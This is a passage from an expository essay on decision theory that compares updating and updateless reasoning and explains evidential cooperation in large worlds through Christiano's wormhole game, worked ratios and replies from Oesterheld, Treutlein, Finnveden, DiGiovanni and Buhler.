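Altruists have less reason to stop caring. If the two Pauls both want to give their money away, each will still pay $1 so that the other gets $2, because the money does as much good in either city. It is less clear whether an altruist should care about a world that doesn't exist, and Christiano accepts that rational people could differ. He believes his altruistic preferences are roughly stable, unlike his selfish ones, partly because of uncertainty about which world is real. Like the traveller at the cash machine, a player who sees an empty box might exist only in the predictor's imagination.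 An altruist in that position would leave the small box so that someone outside could get $10,000. A selfish player would take the $1,000, since the person outside is someone else.

The same difference appears in the wormhole game. In the illustration with invented numbers, a player who has watched many people defect has ruled out the world where most people cooperate. An altruist who still cares about that world has a reason to keep using a C of 0.64, while a selfish player has no such reason and is left with a C of zero.

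One reader objected that fixing one's future preferences resembles brainwashing another agent. Christiano agreed that a creature with changing goals should respect its earlier and later selves much as it respects other agents. But he thought the transparent boxes were an unusually clear case, because the player's original preferences are already a reasonable compromise between those of the later versions. Another reader doubted that most of the benefit comes from trades that leave every version better off. Keeping the original preferences also affects which versions exist, and helps some at the expense of others.

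### Whether an earlier perspective has authority

The arguments against updating depend on judging a choice from a perspective that the agent no longer has. DiGiovanni, a critic of updatelessness, sees no reason to defer to that perspective. The criticism draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats the same person at two times as two decision-makers who may share values but have different evidence. The earlier one should bind the later one to a plan if it can. But intending to leave the small box doesn't bind the later self, who gains nothing by leaving $1,000 behind after seeing that the big box is empty.

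The rescued traveller in the desert raises the same question. One argument for paying the driver is that a traveller who would have gone to great lengths beforehand to guarantee payment might as well pay. DiGiovanni responds by imagining that the traveller's mother, who values the traveller's life as much as the traveller does, meets them in town after the rescue. The driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, and DiGiovanni sees the traveller's position as similar.

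DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, applies this reasoning to Dutch books. If Beauty can commit before the experiment, she will commit to refusing the second bet and avoid a sure loss. If she can't, she decides on each bet separately, and each is good given her beliefs at the time, so she never chooses the losing combination as a whole.

This defence is weaker when similar bets keep coming. If half the statements an agent checks are true, an updating agent's copies lose about $4.5N per calculator bet, and the agent cares about that money. DiGiovanni can reply that an agent who foresaw this would commit to refusing. But an agent who did not foresee it, or could not commit, would keep losing money.

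Another objection is that beliefs shouldn't depend on values. If updating is a mistake for an altruistic EDT agent but not for a selfish one, two people who saw the same calculator display should form different beliefs about X because they care about different things. Christiano can answer that he is only asking altruists to leave the update out of a calculation that already accounts for it, which doesn't require them to change their view of the calculator.

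DiGiovanni also points out that an agent can go wrong by updating too little. Suppose a coin is tossed for ten people in a room. On heads, one person chosen at random gets a red jacket, and on tails everyone does. Each person in red can take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A selfish person in red who still gives heads a 50% chance expects to gain $2 and accepts. But judged before the toss, a policy of accepting loses 25 cents on average, because on heads each person has only a one in ten chance of getting a jacket and being offered the bet. A UDT agent avoids this mistake by comparing policies from the start, including what happens if it gets no jacket.

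DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, objects to using a verdict about what to choose to justify claims about how to choose. Christiano is open to this objection when he says the answer to the calculator bet is "clearly" 99%. But his case does not rest only on that verdict, because he also identifies the two places where the evidence enters the sum.

Another objection, from a commenter, is that many agents will have reason to make themselves updateless, so most agents that ever exist may descend from ones that did. The commenter thought it would be strange if updating were correct and almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them not to, which gives agents without such predecessors no reason to follow them. The players in the wormhole game have made no earlier commitments either, so on DiGiovanni's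 view they should use whatever C remains after they update on everything they have seen.

### Which prior to use

UDT can be defended from the standpoint of someone designing an agent, without relying on the authority of an earlier self. In the transparent boxes problem, the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one, so the best design leaves the small box in both cases. The defence also holds that what makes something a single agent is that its decisions serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. But an agent that cares only about the actual world, whichever that turns out to be, can update without working against its own purposes. This fits Christiano's view that the disagreement is about preferences.

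However, UDT needs a prior, and the decision problem doesn't supply one. In the illustration, C was 0.64 only because the two possible leanings were equally likely by stipulation. Finnveden is sympathetic to EDT and thinks updating leads it into "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors". But real people have no complete, coherent prior to keep. They form beliefs when a question comes up, and those beliefs often contradict each other. Making them coherent takes reasoning, and updating on the results of that reasoning can itself cause double counting.

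One reply to Finnveden was that an agent needs some basic beliefs to use EDT at all. Any two correlated agents would have to share these beliefs, so one couldn't have learned them without the other. Finnveden found this plausible but not very robust, since it seems to require all correlated agents to start from the same core of beliefs. Another reply was that people who think an ideal agent would be updateless should act on their best guess of what the ideal prior would recommend. For a player in the wormhole game, that means estimating how correlated two strangers' choices would have seemed before anyone had watched anyone play. Christiano gives no figure for this.

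## How the three reasons combine in a very large universe

A correlation too weak to matter in one game can still matter if enough people are playing. Suppose pairs of strangers play the wormhole game throughout a very large universe. The player's choice is slight evidence about what each of them does, and the player may care a little about each of them. Christiano points out that even if C and K are tiny on average, their sums over all those people can be enormous. Most of what the player cares about, and most of what the choice is evidence about, is then in other people's games. This idea is usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

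### The test for many games

Everyone who plays somewhere now has their own C and K, from the player's point of view. E[C] and E[K] are the averages over all of them. E[CK] is the average of C times K, multiplied person by person. Cooperating then compares with defecting as follows:

1. If the player cooperates, the expected share of people who cooperate is higher by E[C].
2. Each extra cooperator spares a partner a 2% risk. The partners are a random draw from everyone, so the player values their survival at E[K] on average. The benefit is 2% × E[C] × E[K].
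3. Each extra cooperator takes on a 1% risk. These people are not a random draw, because people who are more correlated with the player are more likely to be among them. The downside is 1% × E[CK].

So the player should cooperate if

E[CK] / (E[C] × E[K]) < 2,

or below X in general. If C and K are unrelated, the ratio is 1, and cooperating is worthwhile for any X above 1. The ratio is higher if the people the player cares about most are also the people most correlated with the player. Dividing every C by a thousand leaves it unchanged. This removes a difficulty with the two-player test, which depends on how large C is.

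For example, suppose a player values only the 10% of people who share the player's values, with a K of 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. In the table, the C of everyone else is one unit.

| | Sharers twice as correlated | Sharers three times as correlated |
|---|---|---|
| E[C] | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| E[K] | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E[CK] | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ratio | 1.82 | 2.5 |
| Choice | Cooperate | Defect |

In the first case, people who share the player's values are 18% of the extra cooperators but only 10% of those who benefit. They still gain overall, because the benefit is twice the downside. In the second case, they are 25% of the extra cooperators, so they lose overall. They break even when the player's correlation with them is 2.25 times as strong as with everyone else.

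The universe has to be large because the player's own game counts against cooperating. In that game, a player who cooperates is certain to take on the 1% risk, and the partner probably has different values. If C is 0.002 for people who share the player's values and 0.001 for everyone else, the other games outweigh the player's own once about 40,000 other people are playing.

Impartial players usually pass the test because they care about many people elsewhere, for reasons that may have little to do with how those people make decisions. Selfish players usually fail because they care only about near-copies of themselves elsewhere, who are also the people most correlated with them. If C is 1 for a few near-copies and 0.01 for everyone else, the ratio is close to 100. Christiano expects most humans to be partly impartial and partly selfish, so whether they pass depends on the numbers.

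Christiano also warns that C depends on the opponent as well as on who is choosing. A player facing a thinking stranger might decide quite differently from a copy of that player facing a rock. Cooperation makes most sense with strangers whose values somebody correlated with the player might have had. He thinks such complications change the recommended policy, but on balance give impartial players a stronger reason to cooperate with each other.

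### Helping other people's values

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017), the founding work on ECL, used a different kind of cooperation. It extended Hofstadter's superrationality to agents who can never meet but care about what happens in each other's part of the universe. Cooperating here means doing something locally that a distant agent would value. Suppose someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering is left. They can do one more unit of good by their own values, or 100 units by the values of distant agents who care about art, science and happy societies. Somewhere else, an art lover may have plenty of art and an easy way to relieve suffering. If the two think alike, each has reason to promote the other's values.

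In Oesterheld's sample calculation, every agent makes the same choice: either benefit its own values or benefit those of *k* others picked at random. If all of them help, each is helped *k* times on average. Helping is therefore better if *k* times the benefit exceeds what the agent gives up, and an agent's own values get no priority. This agrees with Christiano's test when C is the same for everyone, since the ratio is then 1.

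The argument holds even if most agents never cooperate. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents are uncorrelated with the player. If a billion others remain, and each is 1% more likely to cooperate given that the player does, the expected number of cooperators is still 10 million higher when the player cooperates. He also denies that this is a gamble on a tiny chance of a huge payoff. If the correlations are mostly independent of each other, many more agents almost certainly cooperate when the player does. The argument would become such a gamble only if the player were probably correlated with nobody and had a small chance of being correlated with everyone.

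The agents who benefit also don't need to be able to return the favour. In one of Oesterheld's examples, people in a long line can each take $2 or give $5 to the next person, and they don't know their own place. Nobody can repay the person behind them. But giving is evidence that the person behind gives too, so an EDT agent gives. If everyone knows their place, the first person takes the $2, because there is nobody behind to give them anything. The second person can predict this, so they take the $2 too, and so on down the line, unless the players are updateless.

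### Whether ECL needs kindness

Christiano describes ECL as a combination of correlation and kindness, and several readers objected in the comments on his essay. One said that an agent has to care about what happens in the opponent's universe, whether or not the opponent survives. Another pointed out that paperclip maximisers have a reason to take part, though they care about nobody's welfare. Christiano replied that an agent has to care about what happens to other agents, but that these might be "other paperclippers". He thought the size of the universe makes no difference to someone who cares only about their own fate. The reader preferred to say that an agent has to care about what happens far away, for instance by wanting paperclips to exist there.

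The dispute is mostly about the word "kindness". In the wormhole game the stakes are lives, so a paperclip maximiser gives a high K to any player who would go on to make paperclips. Oesterheld gives an example in which 20 sadists play a donation game where the payoffs are hours to spend torturing someone. If their decisions are similar enough, each does best by cooperating, which increases the total amount of torture. ECL therefore works without goodwill, though it does require preferences about distant places. Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members and could not exist under our laws of physics, so nothing anyone does here could help them by their own values.

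### Trades between unequal groups

Real agents have different options and beliefs, so it is often unclear what counts as cooperating. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem between types of agent, where a type is a set of values together with a situation. When there are many agents, what an agent does for itself in its own universe becomes a negligible part of the total. A compromise is then good for a type if its expected gains from other types' concessions are at least as large as its expected losses from its own type's concessions. These gains and losses are weighted by how common the agent believes each type to be, so an agent who is certain that everyone elsewhere is of its own type has nobody to trade with.

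This has the same form as Christiano's test, with the losses of one's own type replacing E[CK]. Treutlein also considers agents who think their own type is more likely to contain cooperators, and shows that this is equivalent to giving that type more weight. In the first column of the table, people who share the player's values would count for 18% instead of 10%. Extra weight on one's own type can shrink the gains quickly. In an example with two types and square-root returns to resources, the gains fall roughly with the square of each type's belief in the other. With logarithmic returns, they fall more slowly.

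In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out when two unequal groups can make a deal. Alice wants paperclips and lives where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob wants staples and lives where both cost $6. Each thinks that following the deal makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to follow it. If they are the only two agents, this correlation is too weak for a deal. Alice can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make only one paperclip for each staple he gives up. Multiplying these two rates together, and then by 0.1 twice, gives 0.06, but a deal requires more than 1.

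Suppose there are huge numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob, and each thinks that following the deal makes others of their own kind 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. An agent's losses in its own universe no longer matter much, so the test compares its influence over the other group with its influence over its own group. The result is 6 × (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) = 1.5, so a deal is possible. If the groups are equally large, an agent like Bob has to give up between two and three staples for each paperclip that an agent like Alice gives up. Outside that range, one side expects to lose. Some deal exists whatever the groups' sizes, because the terms can adjust to them.

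The ratio can differ between the two sides. Someone who uses EDT and thinks that many distant AIs also use it, but that few people do, might have more influence over the average AI than over the average person. Finnveden expects the AIs' doubts about their own influence over people to offset this.

Agents who can't communicate also have to settle on the same compromise. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over no deal, because it may stand out as a natural choice. But a smaller group can sometimes do better by leaving the others out. In one of Finnveden's examples, two people can each press a button that gives the other $3 but takes $1 from the presser and $1 from a bystander. If both press, they gain $2 each and the bystander loses $2. The bystander can also give something up to help them, but all three together can gain at most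 $3. A three-way deal therefore can't match the $4 the pair gets alone without leaving the bystander worse off than if nobody cooperated.

### When correlation follows values

The result of the worked example depends heavily on whether people are more correlated with those who share their values. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that they plausibly are much more correlated with such people. If that correlation is 100 times as high as with others, the ratio in the example is 9.2, so a player should defect unless defecting exposes the other player to a risk of more than 9.2%.

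The ratio can't go above 10 in that example, because a random partner has a one in ten chance of sharing the player's values. This limit depends on some of the help going to people with the same values, whereas in Finnveden's kind of trade all of it goes to the other group. If each group is 100 times as correlated with its own members as with the other group, the product of the two exchange rates has to be above 10,000 for the trade to be worthwhile.

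In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim Buhler gives a reason to expect this pattern. Two agents' decisions are probably correlated because the agents have a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, which also shapes what they value. Buhler compares this with animals that look and behave exactly alike, which are usually related and have only occasionally evolved the resemblance separately. Similarly, a person's decisions just after lunch are more likely to match their own decisions before lunch than those of a random believer in superrationality from another galaxy. Buhler accepts that people should take part in ECL in theory, but thinks they know too little about the values of their distant counterparts for ECL to change what they do.

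Buhler acknowledges in a footnote that the gains might still be large if there are enough correlated agents. But a larger population doesn't help by itself, because in both Christiano's test and Finnveden's it raises the gains and the losses together.

Oesterheld anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a decision theory is a way of pursuing goals and is compatible with almost any of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, for instance, agree that decision theory should go beyond causation but have quite different values. Oesterheld expected some link between values and decision-making, but thought it very unlikely to be strong enough to make ECL much less relevant. Buhler answers that a shared decision theory is not enough. Two agents must also process evidence in similar ways and have seen similar evidence, and in humans even a change of mood could break the match. This weakens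 Oesterheld's reply, but a match that fragile may also fail between people with the same values. The ratio depends on how much more often it fails between people with different values, which neither Oesterheld nor Buhler has measured.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of common objections with replies, offers two further answers. First, even if a player is correlated with only a narrow group, that group's values may be typical of a much wider one, such as all evolved civilisations. Second, agents in very different situations could all make the same abstract commitment to benefit the values of everyone they are correlated with. Their decisions to commit might be similar even if their later actions are not.

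A commenter doubted the second answer because intending to help agents with other values doesn't ensure that one's later self will do it. The later self's choice is evidence about what others facing a similar choice will do, and given what the later self already knows, it may give no further evidence about who made the commitment. Someone could instead try to change their own values, perhaps by spending time with people whose values differ. But the more specific the method, the fewer distant agents are making a comparable decision.

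These disagreements lead to very different practical estimates. Oesterheld has said that, for his own values, acting on ECL is worth about as much as multiplying his resources, and those of correlated agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. DiGiovanni wrote that the sceptical case "basically holds up", but did not consider it especially important.

### Strangers who predict each other weakly

Reciprocity could help a player whose values make the ratio too high. On its own, it works only if the stranger can predict this particular player well, which Christiano thinks civilisations like ours can't do. Combined with correlation and kindness, it may work even if the stranger's predictions are much less accurate.

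Suppose the stranger can see a few facts about the player that would fit a large set S of possible players. Suppose also that the stranger's beliefs about S are accurate on average, and that the stranger is more likely to cooperate with someone who seems likely to cooperate. If S has a million members and one more of them cooperates, the stranger's estimate of the probability that each member cooperates rises by only a millionth, which barely helps the player. But all million members benefit from the same small rise when they face such a stranger, so the total effect is as large as if the stranger had recognised the one who cooperated.

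Let r be how strongly the stranger reciprocates, from 0 for someone who ignores the prediction to 1 for someone whose chance of cooperating rises as much as the estimate does. If the player cooperates, the share of cooperators in S is higher by E[C], now averaged over S, and strangers facing members of S are likelier to cooperate by r × E[C]. The benefit is 2% × r × E[C] × E[K], and the downside is still 1% × E[CK]. So the player should cooperate if

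E[CK] / (E[C] × E[K]) < 2r.

Christiano states the condition more loosely, saying that the correlation between C and K has to be weaker than half the extent to which the other player reciprocates (r). If the ratio measures that correlation, this condition would rule out cooperating even when C and K are unrelated, because the ratio is then 1 and the limit is at most 0.5. His benefits and costs give a limit of 2r instead, so a player with a ratio of 1 should cooperate if r is above 0.5, and one with a ratio of 1.82 should cooperate if r is above 0.91.

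What the stranger knows about the player can lower the ratio. Suppose a fifth of all players tend to overthink things. The player is six times as correlated with them as with everyone else, and values half of them and nobody else. Over all players the ratio is 3, which is too high even if r is 1. But if the stranger can see that the player overthinks things, S contains only overthinkers, who all have the same C, so the ratio is 1. Overthinking made both decisions and values more similar, and everyone in S now has that habit.

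This is a partial answer to DiGiovanni's objection. If the stranger knew the player's values exactly, everyone in S would share them. K would then be the same throughout S and the ratio would be 1, however closely correlation follows values. This answer helps selfish players much less, because even among people who look alike to the stranger, the ones they care about are still their near-copies, who are also most correlated with them.

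The stranger also needs a reason to reciprocate. Christiano thinks the best one is that the stranger expects the player to be more likely to cooperate if the stranger does. In practice, both would follow a policy of cooperating with anyone who follows a similar policy. He expects this to work when both are impartial enough, are inclined to accept the argument, and can learn enough about each other to check.

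Christiano calls the treatment of the stranger's uncertainty the "most dicy" step. It assumes that the player's choice is as strongly correlated with the stranger's beliefs about S as with what members of S actually do, even if both correlations are tiny. If the stranger's beliefs shift only half as much as the members' behaviour, the limit falls from 2r to r, and even an impartial player with a ratio of 1 has no reason to cooperate. Modelling a stranger who can't reason accurately about people who overthink things might require a larger S, perhaps including logically impossible versions of those people. Christiano finds the assumption much more plausible for a UDT agent, which has not updated on whatever shaped the stranger's beliefs, but thinks it could be wrong even then.
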